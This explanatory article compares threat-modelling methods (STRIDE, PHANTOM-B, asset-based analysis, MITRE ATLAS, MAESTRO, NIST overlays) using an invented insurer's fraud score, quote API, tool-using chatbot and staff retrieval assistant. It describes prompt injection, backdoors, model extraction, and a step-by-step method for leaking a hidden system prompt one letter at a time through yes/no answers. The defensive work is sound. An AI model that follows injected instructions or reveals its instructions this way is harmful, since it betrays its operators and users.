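# Threat Modelling for AI Deployments by System Type: Batch Scoring, Real-Time APIs, Tool-Using Chatbots and Internal Retrieval

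## What threat modelling is, and four common ways of deploying a model

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, from a description of a system, what an attacker could do to it and what its owners should do in response. The result is a threat model, a written record of the system, the possible attacks and the planned responses. The practice is well established in software engineering, and Microsoft has had documented methods since 1999, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008).

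Organisations also apply threat modelling to systems that contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. There are four common ways to deploy such a model. In batch scoring, a scheduled job runs the model over many stored records and saves the results for later use. A real-time prediction API is a network service that answers each request immediately with the model's output. A tool-using chatbot has a language model (a model that generates text) that can call other software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. An internal retrieval system is an assistant for staff that finds passages in an organisation's own documents and uses a language model to answer questions from them.

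### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners and academics, reduces the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well enough. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, explains the reasoning behind each question in a later white paper, *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

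To answer the question "What are we working on?", a team describes the system. Teams often sketch it on a whiteboard first and turn the sketch into a formal diagram later. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen every decision it has already made. He also wants each team to start with its own part. The people who write a mobile app know the threats to the app, and a separate team knows the servers behind it.

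That division of labour has a drawback. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* warns that a team can deal with every threat to every component and still be unable to prove that the whole is secure. Many threats appear only when two systems are connected, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The standard example is a program whose designers never expected it to face the internet.

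A team can answer "what can go wrong?" by discussing it freely or by using a checklist. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm but found that they did much better with some structure.

The team then chooses a response to each threat, and Shostack lists four. The team can mitigate the threat with a control, which is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack. It can also eliminate the threat by removing the feature that causes it, accept the risk, or transfer the risk to someone else, for example through an insurance policy. As an example of elimination, Shostack says that a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never looks at them again does better to stop collecting them than to guard them.

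For the last question, the Manifesto asks whether the team did a "good enough" job, whereas Shostack asks whether it did a good one. He grants that "good enough" suits organisations that are just starting, but he thinks it draws attention away from the long run, where a company can check whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or less serious problems than before. The simplest way to answer the question is a mechanical check that the team drew a diagram, found some threats, filed tickets for them and fixed the problems.

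### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Threat modellers usually answer "what are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's outside parties, processes and data stores, and the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines a process as a task that receives, changes or redirects input, and an external entity as anything outside the owner's direct control. In a diagram of an online shop, the shopper is an external entity, the web server is a process, the order database is a data store, and an arrow from shopper to server represents the order.

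Teaching notes from Edinburgh Napier University add the rule that every data flow must start or end at a process. Two databases never exchange data by themselves, so an arrow drawn directly between them leaves out the program that does the copying, which an attacker might target.

A trust boundary is a place in a data-flow diagram where data or commands pass between parties or components with different privileges. Engineers have drawn these diagrams since the 1970s, and Shostack + Friends Blog describes the trust boundary as the critical later addition. Salesforce's *Create a Threat Model* gives the example of a blog whose anonymous readers, author and administrator are all outside the web server's trust zone. Although the company trusts the administrator, that person is outside the zone because their commands arrive over the same kind of connection as everyone else's and the server has to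 check who sent them.

The diagram also helps a team see the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system, get something out or change its parts. The team sees more of the attack surface when it draws more of the system. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, shows this with two diagrams of AI systems.

One diagram covers only access through an API. A user's request travels from a browser to the API, which checks the user's credentials and permissions and passes the request to a model. The chapter marks the browser as a low-trust zone, the API as medium-trust, and the databases and model behind it as high-trust. The other diagram also shows where engineers build the model. A service collects training data from outside sources, engineers train the model in a notebook (an interactive programming page) and save it as a file, and a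 deployment step moves the file to the live server. Someone could tamper with the model at any of these steps, before any user sends a request.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is the best-known checklist for the second question. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended it to all Microsoft product teams for use at the design stage. The name is an acronym of six threat types:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, as when a thief logs in with a stolen username and password.
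- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, as when an intruder edits the prices in a shop's database.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, as when a customer disputes an order and the shop has kept no log.
- Information disclosure is showing data to someone who should not see it, as when a web page displays one customer's invoices to another.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable, as when a flood of requests takes a ticket site offline.
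- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights one should not have, as when an ordinary member of a forum finds a way to act as its administrator.

Shostack's 2008 paper describes how Microsoft combined the checklist with the diagram in a method called "STRIDE per element". The team goes through the diagram one element at a time and asks which of the six types of threat could affect it. In the online shop, the obvious candidates are spoofing and repudiation for the shopper, and tampering, disclosure and denial of service for the order database.

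The STRIDE categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* says that the scheme is not a rigorous classification, since an attacker who gains an administrator's rights can then tamper with data. The scheme is still useful because each category has its own known remedies, so a team that has categorised a threat already has an idea of what to do about it. Practitioners disagree on how well a checklist for conventional software suits AI, and a writer in Infosecurity Magazine argues that it needs to be supplemented with newer frameworks.

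### Attacks on machine-learning models

STRIDE sorts threats by their effect on a system. Researchers in machine-learning security also use terms that sort attacks by method. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out standard terms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Six of the field's attack classes matter for the four deployments.

Data poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Spammers tried it on Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail, by sending millions of emails meant to mislead it.

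Evasion means crafting an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong output. The attack doesn't change the model, and the altered input may look normal to a person. For example, small markings on a stop sign can cause an image classifier to label it as a speed limit sign.

Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or part of one, from its answers to queries. Attackers often do this so that they can study the copy and prepare stronger attacks on the original.

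Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance when all the training records come from patients with one rare disease.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. The user may be trying to make the model reveal its operator's hidden instructions, or to misuse the software connected to it.

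In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a stored document. The victim is often an ordinary user who has typed nothing unusual.

Both forms of prompt injection work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text through one channel, with no reliable separation between them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website runs what a visitor typed as a database command.

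The same taxonomy lists the access each attack requires. This is helpful because a threat modeller can often establish who has access more easily than who has a motive. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, and evasion requires control over an input. Extraction and membership inference can work with only query access, which is the ability to send requests and see the responses. Indirect prompt injection requires what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to change something the model will read while it is in use.

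The six classes do not cover every threat to a deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security taxonomies, but a stolen administrator password or an unpatched server threatens a fraud model as much as any other program. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* separates threats to an AI system, such as theft of a company's model, from threats that come from it, such as the use of a chatbot to write a phishing email to a stranger. Threats that come from a system need a different analysis.

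### Four deployments at one insurer

Tarnbrook Insurance is an invented company that runs all four deployments: a nightly fraud score, a price-quote API, a customer chatbot and a search assistant for staff.

**The nightly fraud score** is a batch job that scores the day's claims. Customers enter claims through a web form with photographs and invoices, and garages and clinics add their bills. At two in the morning, a program on Tarnbrook's own servers loads the model, gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and writes the scores to a table. Claimants never see the scores. The next morning, a payment program pays the claims with low scores, and the rest go to investigators. Twice a year, engineers retrain the model on old claims and what the investigators concluded about them.

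Batch jobs of this kind typically run every hour or every day and store their predictions in a database, as ML in Production's *Batch Inference vs Online Inference* describes. Google's course for engineers, *Production ML systems*, points out that staff can check batch predictions before anyone uses them, which is an advantage for security. However, an update takes hours or days to reach the results.

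**The price-quote API** returns a price in under a second, while the customer waits. Visitors to Tarnbrook's website, and price-comparison sites acting for their own visitors, send it a driver's age, postcode and type of car. The API checks the request and passes it to a pricing model on Tarnbrook's servers. If the customer accepts the price, it becomes part of a contract.

With a real-time API, nobody can inspect every prediction before the caller receives it. Google suggests monitoring predictions in aggregate, for example through the average price per hour, but admits that this reveals a problem only after the damage has begun to spread. The caller sees an exact output for every input and can send another request immediately, whereas a claimant cannot see the fraud model's exact outputs.

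**The customer chatbot** takes input from logged-in customers. An outside supplier runs its language model, and a program at Tarnbrook manages the conversation. That program sends the model Tarnbrook's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request to call a tool with certain values, such as a refund of £40 on a given policy. If the model requests a tool, the program makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model returns a reply.

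Vassilev and colleagues call software that works in this loop an "agent". Tarnbrook's agent has tools to look up a policy, change an address and issue a refund. The customer sees the replies, but part of the model's output goes to software that acts on it, so an error can move money before anyone reads the output.

**The staff assistant** works in two stages. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits Tarnbrook's claim files into passages and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and software can find texts with similar meanings by comparing their embeddings. When a claims handler asks whether a customer has reported water damage before, the assistant computes an embedding of the question, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and puts them into a prompt. A language model on Tarnbrook's servers then writes an answer from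 those passages. The handler reads the answer and decides what to do about the claim.

The input here comes from staff, who write the questions, and from the claimants, doctors and solicitors who wrote many of the letters and reports in the files. As Vassilev and colleagues note, the owner of a retrieval system can change what the assistant can draw on without retraining the model. A letter that arrives on Monday can therefore affect an answer on Tuesday, whereas the fraud model can't learn from a false claim until it is next retrained.

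### Where the deployments overlap

Real systems often combine these designs. One reference architecture in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues connects a single language model both to documents and databases and to applications that it can trigger. Tarnbrook's chatbot would match this architecture if it looked up the policy wording before answering. A language model can also do the work of a conventional predictive model, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Tarnbrook could run one every night to summarise new claims. Although this would be a batch job, it would be open to prompt injection because it would read text written by strangers.

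Even where the deployments are separate programs, they share data. When the chatbot changes an address, it writes to a customer record that the fraud job may read the same night. A claimant's letter can be used in the fraud score and also appear among the passages the staff assistant finds. Microsoft's warning about joined systems applies here, because four teams could each draw a correct diagram of their own deployment and all miss the path from one to the next.

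The table compares the four ways of deploying a model as Tarnbrook has set them up. Credentials are the passwords, keys or accounts that a program uses to get access to another system.

| Deployment | Who supplies input | Who sees output | How fast people notice errors | Credentials the system holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly fraud score | Claimants, garages and clinics, through stored claims | Investigators and the payment program | Before payment if staff check the scores; otherwise days or months later | Read access to claims; write access to the score table | The scores, and so which claims Tarnbrook pays without review |
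| Price-quote API | Anyone who asks for a price, directly or through a comparison site | The caller | After prices have gone out, when averages look wrong | Read access to the pricing model and its reference data | No customer records; the price Tarnbrook offers |
| Customer chatbot | Logged-in customers; also the text that tools return | The customer, and the software that carries out tool calls | At once if the customer spots a wrong reply; a wrong refund may wait until staff check the accounts | One account that can open any customer's record and issue refunds; a key for the model supplier | Addresses and refunds |
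| Staff assistant | Staff, through questions; claimants, doctors and solicitors, through documents | Staff | When a handler opens the passage behind an answer, which may never happen | One account that can read every claim file | No records; the decisions that staff base on its answers |

The chatbot and the staff assistant each have more access than the person using them. A customer is entitled to one record, but the chatbot's account can open all of them. A claims handler might be allowed to read only motor claims, while the assistant's account can also read medical files. Both cases are trust boundaries on a data-flow diagram, because a request passes from someone with few privileges to a program with many, and the system has to check at that point which of those privileges the request may use.

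## Starting from the system diagram or from the model and its data

Practitioners disagree about where to start when threat modelling an AI system. Some start with a data-flow diagram, as they would for any other program, and then work through a checklist such as STRIDE. They expect the diagram to show the differences between a chatbot and a price-quote API. Others start with what only a learned model has, such as training data and weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output), and ask what an attacker could read or change. They think a correct diagram can still miss ways the model fails.

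### Starting from the diagram

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a system that answers medical questions from patients and doctors. They adapted the system's design from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots. Their diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three data flows.

The user's question goes through a web application to a program called the task executor, which fetches the patient's records and calls outside services for translation, medical knowledge and data analysis. Another program, the task planner, turns this information into prompts for a language model and exchanges messages with the model until it has an answer. The diagram also shows how new versions of the model arrive from an outside repository and where the system keeps its logs.

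Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the language model as a process. In STRIDE per element, the type of element determines which threats the analyst considers. If they had drawn the model as a data store, the main threats would have been tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service. Treating it as a process adds spoofing and elevation of privilege. For instance, an attacker could impersonate the task planner and send the model prompts, or careless access settings could let the model reach data it should not have.

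If the system had called a supplier's model over the internet, the model would have been an external entity in the diagram. The main threats would then have been spoofing and repudiation. An attacker could have stolen the API key or set up a fake copy of the supplier's service.

This supports the claim that deployments differ visibly in a diagram. At Tarnbrook, an outside supplier runs the chatbot's language model, so that model is an external entity. The staff assistant's model runs on Tarnbrook's own servers, which makes it a process, so the team has to consider all six types of threat.

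The healthcare diagram has eight trust boundaries. Components inside a boundary generally trust each other, and the analysts concentrated on data that crosses from one side to the other. The paper gives the threats for one element of each kind:

- For the user (an external entity), they found stolen accounts and missing audit trails.
- For the flow from the user to the web application, they found prompt injection, eavesdropping and floods of requests.
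- For the store of intermediate data, they found altered patient details that could lead to the wrong treatment.
- For the language model (a process), they found fake model updates, direct and indirect prompt injection, and answers containing scripts that run in a reader's browser.

Prompt injection appears twice, and Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because a different control applies in each place. The web application can filter what users type, and further training can make the model better at rejecting hostile prompts. Security staff usually handle the filter and data scientists the training, so both teams can see from the double entry that they need to coordinate.

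Nagaraja and Bahsi took most of these attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They added conventional attacks and two entries from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. They used the diagram to choose which parts of the system to examine and relied on the catalogues for specific attacks, which STRIDE did not supply by itself.

They also left out poisoning of the model's training data, which they expected the supplier to prevent under its contract, and over-reliance on wrong answers, because they assumed the model's outputs were trustworthy. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their own diagram, where data crossing the boundary around the model counts as untrusted.

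Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, offers a short checklist for the language-model parts of a system, so that a team does not have to learn a large catalogue. The name stands for eight threats:

- Prompt injection.
- Hallucination, which is output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense.
- Anthropomorphization, which is treating the model as a person, for example by expecting it to obey "do not do X" because a human would.
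- Non-explainability, when the owner cannot give the reasons for an output, such as why the model preferred one job applicant to another.
- Training issues, meaning bad training data, whether by accident or because an attacker planted it.
- Over-reliance, when people or programs act on an output without checking it.
- Missing security engineering, which covers all the ordinary security work that the team skipped.
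- Biases that the model acquired from its data or from the people who trained it.

Shostack uses a diagram of a typical product to show where the list applies. A client at another company sends a request to the product's front end, which passes it to a language model. The product's owner downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. A team uses PHANTOM-B on the front end and the model, and STRIDE on the whole system.

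He argues that data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models or the servers that connect them to tools. He supports this by drawing the whole product with ordinary processes, flows and boundaries. A language model receives and sends data like any other process, and the downloaded weights arrive over a data flow that someone could tamper with.

The eight items are prompts for discussion, and a team need not worry about which one a threat belongs under. Shostack gives the example of an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who always found it better to approve claims that broke the rules. If a language model processes the claim with no other control, the company pays for a hotel stay that breaks its rules. Shostack considers prompt injection unsolvable at present, so he focuses on what the model controls. At Tarnbrook, a team would use the item on prompt injection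 to consider a customer who types such a story into the chatbot, and the item on over-reliance to consider the refund tool that acts on the result.

Five of the eight items (hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, over-reliance and bias) are failures that can occur without an attacker, so the checklist covers more than security. Shostack wrote it only for people who use language models, and he leaves out threats to those who train them. Tarnbrook's fraud score and quote API contain no language model, so only STRIDE would apply to them. Shostack rates PHANTOM-B, his own tool, as easier to learn and use than ATLAS but less detailed, and he reports no trial.

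*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, keeps the system diagram but adds the rule that architects should treat the model itself as a possible attacker inside the application. Anyone who can get text into a language model may be able to control its output. The team should therefore ask what a hostile user could do with each connection that leaves the model. If the model can call an internal API, for example, that API needs the same identity and permission checks as a public one.

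A narrow connection can still leak information, as Brauchler shows with a service that tells users whether their jokes are funny. The attacker sees only the verdict "funny" or "unfunny", not the model's text. Instead of a joke, the attacker submits an instruction to answer "funny" if the operator's hidden instructions begin with a letter from A to M. Each answer halves the possibilities, so five answers identify one letter of the alphabet, and a script can repeat this for the rest of the text. The model may answer wrongly, but the attacker can ask again. Designers should therefore keep secrets out of the model's instructions altogether.

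Brauchler also proposes a way to divide a system whose model must handle text written by strangers. Suppose a shop's chatbot can place orders and summarise product reviews. The model that talks to the customer never reads the reviews. It writes a placeholder, a separate model without tools summarises the reviews, and ordinary code replaces the placeholder with the summary. A hostile review can spoil the summary but cannot trigger an order. Brauchler concludes that such systems do not necessarily need new security practices, because familiar ones work if architects apply them strictly.

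### Starting from the model and its data

The case for starting from the model and its data is that training infers a model's rules from data, so nobody writes them down, as Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel point out in *Threat Modeling for AI*. An attacker can therefore change what the program does without touching its code, by changing the data, the training process or the tests developers use to judge the model. The three researchers want defenders to list these assets and record what an attacker could do to each one.

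They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings developers choose for the model and its training), the criteria for testing and monitoring, and the results of testing and monitoring.

They also distinguish nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset. Four concern reading: the attacker can read all of the asset, read part of it, infer its properties indirectly, or only observe when someone uses it. Four concern writing: the attacker can change anything, make limited changes, influence the asset through a related one, or contribute data to it without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from its owner.

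These small differences matter because many attacks on models require very little access. A claimant who files a false claim with Tarnbrook cannot read or edit the claims database, but his claim can become a record in the fraud model's next training set.

The method has five steps:

1. The team lists the assets at each stage, from data collection to live use, and records which capabilities each known vulnerability would give an attacker.
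2. The team does the same for assets that come from outside, such as a model someone else trained. It cannot inspect how the supplier made them, so it records what it assumes and why, for example because the supplier has a good reputation or because many researchers have studied the model.
3. The team breaks each known attack down into the weakest capabilities it requires.
4. The team compares the two records. An attack is possible if, for every capability it requires, the attacker could obtain that capability or a stronger one.
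5. The team chooses mitigations.

The paper illustrates this with a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger in the input. The target in its example is a filter that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker first needs to add harmless-looking advertisements with a faint visual pattern to the training data, so that the filter learns to pass anything that carries the pattern. The attacker then needs to put the pattern on an offensive advertisement and submit it, so the attack fails if they cannot afford the advertising space.

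Step 2 covers the poisoned training data that Nagaraja and Bahsi left to the supplier. With the asset method, the team would have to write down its trust in the supplier as an assumption and justify it, and anyone could challenge it later.

The paper's main case study, of a retrieval system for company documents, is less persuasive. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues judged the documents and stored embeddings to be well protected, but thought a cleverly worded question might get past the filter that screens prompts, so they recommended work on the filter. A team with a data-flow diagram would probably have reached the same conclusion, because the filter stands between the users and the model. The case study also begins from an architecture diagram with boundaries on it, so it shows that the method is workable but not that it finds anything a diagram would miss.

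Step 3 requires knowledge of the attacks themselves, which published lists can supply. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. Its main division is between predictive systems, which classify things or estimate quantities, and generative systems, which produce text or images. Most AI in industry is still predictive, according to the taxonomy. Besides membership inference and model extraction, it lists two privacy attacks on predictive systems: reconstructing training records, and inferring facts about the training data as a whole. A team responsible for a fraud score or a quote API can work from the predictive part and ignore prompt injection.

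ATLAS is organised around the steps of an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it as a companion to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. A "tactic" in ATLAS is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, such as reconnaissance, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. A team takes an attack from ATLAS and checks whether each step could happen in its system. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using ATLAS as a shared vocabulary, because teams without one often overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

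The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The following May, MITRE (2026) announced that one of its projects had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to improve coverage of agents and language models. EC-Council, a training company, now counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

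Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object to catalogues of this kind because a team has to re-examine its whole system for each new attack. With their method, the team keeps its record of capabilities and only has to check the new attack's requirements against it.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence behind it. The grade "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A team that ranks threats by likelihood should therefore check the grade and not assume that every entry records what criminals do.

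ATLAS is also useful for studying attacks on a single product. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous supervision, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques should disrupt more than one attack.

Nagaraja and Bahsi found that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue had no equivalent for three threats on OWASP's list: unsafe handling of a model's output, giving a model too much power to act, and over-reliance. All three concern what people and programs do with the output, which someone who starts from the model is most likely to overlook. MITRE has since added techniques for agents, so the gap may be smaller now.

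*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) reports other omissions, including theft of models through commercial language-model APIs. The paper collects 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. The omissions need checking by hand because a language model extracted the details from the research papers. Nagaraja and Bahsi had already matched OWASP's entry on model theft to an ATLAS technique, so the missing item may be a particular variant of the attack.

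MAESTRO, a threat modelling method for agents, divides the system into seven layers. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it omits attacks on learned models, interactions between agents, and the unpredictability of an agent's decisions. The table applies the seven layers to Tarnbrook's chatbot.

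| Layer | In Tarnbrook's chatbot | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The supplier's language model | The supplier delivers a model with a backdoor |
| 2. Data operations | Customer and policy records | An intruder copies the records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that manages the conversation and calls the tools | A software library in the program contains malicious code |
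| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the program | An attacker moves from another server to this one |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and performance reports | An attacker falsifies the logs to hide misuse |
| 6. Security and compliance, which runs through the other layers | Any AI tool that Tarnbrook uses to detect attacks | An attacker evades the tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The customers and the tools the chatbot can use | A customer manipulates the chatbot into misusing the refund tool |

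The team looks for threats within each of the seven layers and then between them. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied the layers to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. Working through the layers helps a team notice parts it might leave out of a diagram, such as the logs. But the layers sort components by function, so the team still has to work out which components exchange data.

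Users of MAESTRO also have to keep up with changes. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance opened *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which has ten layers in three groups, for peer review. Shostack rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as "very high", partly because it does not follow the four questions.

### Two threat models of the price-quote API

Tarnbrook's quote API is a good test case because it is simple and has no language model. Suppose one team starts from a diagram and another from the assets.

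The diagram team draws website visitors and price-comparison sites as external entities, the API and the pricing model as processes, and the model file and the reference data as data stores. A trust boundary separates the callers from the API. The team then applies STRIDE to each element:

- Spoofing: somebody steals the key that identifies a comparison site and sends requests in its name.
- Tampering: a comparison site shows its visitors a different price from the one Tarnbrook sent, or an intruder replaces the model file.
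- Repudiation: a customer insists that the quote was £300, and Tarnbrook has no record of it.
- Information disclosure: an error message reveals how the reference data is organised.
- Denial of service: a flood of requests stops the API from answering anyone.
- Elevation of privilege: a malformed request makes the API run the caller's code with the API's own rights.

The team can also follow Brauchler and treat the pricing model as an attacker. The model can only return a number, so the team needs little more than a rule that rejects prices outside a sensible range. The same exercise would take much longer for the chatbot, because its model can request refunds and address changes.

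The asset team asks what an ordinary caller can do to each asset without breaking into anything. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse a language model behind an API this way, and most of their reasoning also applies to prices.

| Asset | What an ordinary caller can do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Send any driver, postcode and car that the API accepts | Searching for combinations that the model prices far too low |
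| Prices | Read the exact price for every request | Collecting examples from which to train a copy of the model |
| Details about prices | Nothing, unless the API also lists the factors behind a price | Copying the model with fewer requests |
| Model weights | Infer them indirectly from requests and prices | Model extraction |
| Training data | Infer facts about it, to the extent that the model has memorised records | Membership inference |
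| Monitoring results | Contribute to them, because each request counts towards the average price per hour | Hiding a series of very cheap quotes among expensive ones |

The diagram team would probably miss most of this, because nothing in it looks like a violation. The caller is allowed to ask for prices, the connection is secure, and Tarnbrook wants the caller to see the answer. The damage comes from what ten thousand answers reveal together, or from a weakness in what the model learned about rare cars. Someone who already knew about model extraction could list it under information disclosure, but using STRIDE would not have led them to it.

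The asset team would miss the disputed quote, because none of the nine capabilities corresponds to repudiation. It would also have no reason to notice that some prices pass through another company's website, or that an old test version of the API still accepts requests without checking who sent them. Both teams would find the flood of requests and the replaced model file.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell defenders to use their existing security analysis to identify the ways of reaching each asset, so they would not expect the method to find everything by itself. At many companies, that existing analysis is a data-flow diagram with STRIDE.

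### Objections and replies

Huang's complaint about unpredictability is the most common objection to diagrams. A chatbot may refuse a request one day and grant it the next, so an analyst cannot list everything it will do. Shostack partly agrees, saying that even the best defences for language models work only with some probability.

Brauchler replies that the software around the model can still be deterministic. Suppose the refund tool accepts only policies belonging to the logged-in customer, and only amounts up to £50. A request for £5,000 then fails every time, whatever led the model to make it. The analyst does not have to predict the model's behaviour and can assume it will send the worst possible request across each boundary.

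This reply works when engineers can write a simple rule to identify harmful actions. The £50 limit does not stop a £40 refund that Tarnbrook doesn't owe, and a price-range check does not catch a £310 quote that should have been £520. Brauchler recognises the difficulty in his example of a model that shuts down a factory when it detects danger. Engineers can add a separate check that stops production under conditions they know to be dangerous, but writing a rule for when to ignore the model's alarm is much harder.

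*Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, concludes that STRIDE breaks down because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. The healthcare study suggests a partial solution, which is to draw the model as a process, so that all six types of threat apply, and the data it keeps as a separate store. But an agent can also be a trusted insider to one program and a possible attacker to another, which a single symbol does not show, so the analyst has to consider each connection separately, as Brauchler recommends.

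Supporters of diagrams object in turn that a list of assets and attacks ignores how the system is wired. Nagaraja and Bahsi criticise earlier threat models of language-model systems for naming threats without linking them to components, so that nobody could tell where to put a control. Listing "poisoned data" as a threat would not show Tarnbrook the path from the chatbot's address tool to the fraud job. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues partly deal with this by having defenders note where one model's output becomes another's input. A team that does this thoroughly will describe in words most of what a data-flow diagram shows.

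People who start from the model and its data can object that a system diagram doesn't show what the model has learned. If Tarnbrook retrains the fraud model on a set of claims that includes a hundred false ones, the diagram doesn't change, although the model now approves claims it used to reject. Shostack and others who start from diagrams would say that Tarnbrook should draw the training process too. That would show the path from claim form to training data, but the team may still see nothing wrong with it, because STRIDE defines tampering as a change without permission, and claimants have permission to submit claims. The idea of an attacker who can only contribute data describes this threat better than anything in STRIDE.

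Most of these writers recommend some combination. Shostack applies STRIDE to the whole system and PHANTOM-B to part of it, Bishop Fox advises using both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most from blending their method with the attack catalogues. Neither Shostack nor Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compared their method with a rival on the same system, so a team has to choose its starting point on practical grounds, such as what changes most often. If Tarnbrook keeps giving its chatbot new tools, an up-to-date diagram will show what each tool connects to. The quote API's connections rarely change, but researchers keep publishing new ways to copy a model, and Tarnbrook can check each one against the asset table in a few minutes.

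## Starting from the type of system or from what it can do

With either of those starting points, every team analyses its own system from the beginning. A third view is that most of this work is unnecessary because most AI deployments fall into a few types. Experts can write down the threats and controls for each type once, and an organisation then only has to find its type and adapt the list. People who hold a fourth view would rather start from what a system can read, change and send than from its type, because one new tool can make a harmless assistant dangerous.

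### Starting from the type of system

A hospital and an insurer that each build a customer chatbot face many of the same attacks. If each works them out alone, they duplicate the effort, and the less experienced one will miss more. Industry generally lacks expertise in AI security, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, so many organisations are likely to be inexperienced. A shared list of attacks lets them use the judgement of people who have studied the subject for years.

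The US standards institute NIST, which published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is working on the most formal scheme of this kind. The scheme consists of overlays, which are selections from SP 800-53, NIST's existing catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems, adjusted for a particular use. In a concept paper released in August 2025, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST therefore sorts mainly by the kind of AI a system contains, though the overlay for developers is based on the organisation's role.

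NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit decisions and job application reviews as examples of predictive AI, and defines agents as systems that decide and act with limited human supervision. Tarnbrook's fraud score and quote API are predictive in this sense, the staff assistant is generative, and the chatbot is a single agent.

The predictive overlay is the furthest along. NIST's (2026) outline for a January workshop describes two uses for it. One is predictive maintenance, in which a model reads sensor data from machines, predicts failures and creates work orders. The other is recruitment, in which a model reads applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed and does the first round of screening. In both, the organisation later updates the model with the real outcomes. The maintenance data belongs to the organisation, whereas anyone can submit a CV. Tarnbrook's fraud score resembles the recruitment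 case because strangers write the input and the outcomes of old cases become training data.

NIST builds the overlay in three steps:

1. It takes the attacks in the taxonomy and matches them with controls from the catalogue.
2. It identifies the controls an organisation should already have, on the assumption that the organisation follows NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact.
3. It adapts the controls to the use case.

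Least privilege is an example of what the third step adds. The standard set of controls already includes it, but NIST advises organisations to consider giving the training pipeline, the live model and the monitoring program separate accounts, each with access only to particular datasets. The outline covers eleven sample controls in this way and lists nearly fifty more as candidates.

One of the eleven is threat modelling, which is not in the standard set. NIST wants developers to keep their understanding of the threats up to date from development to deployment. Its list is therefore meant as a starting point, and an organisation that adopts the overlay still needs its own threat model.

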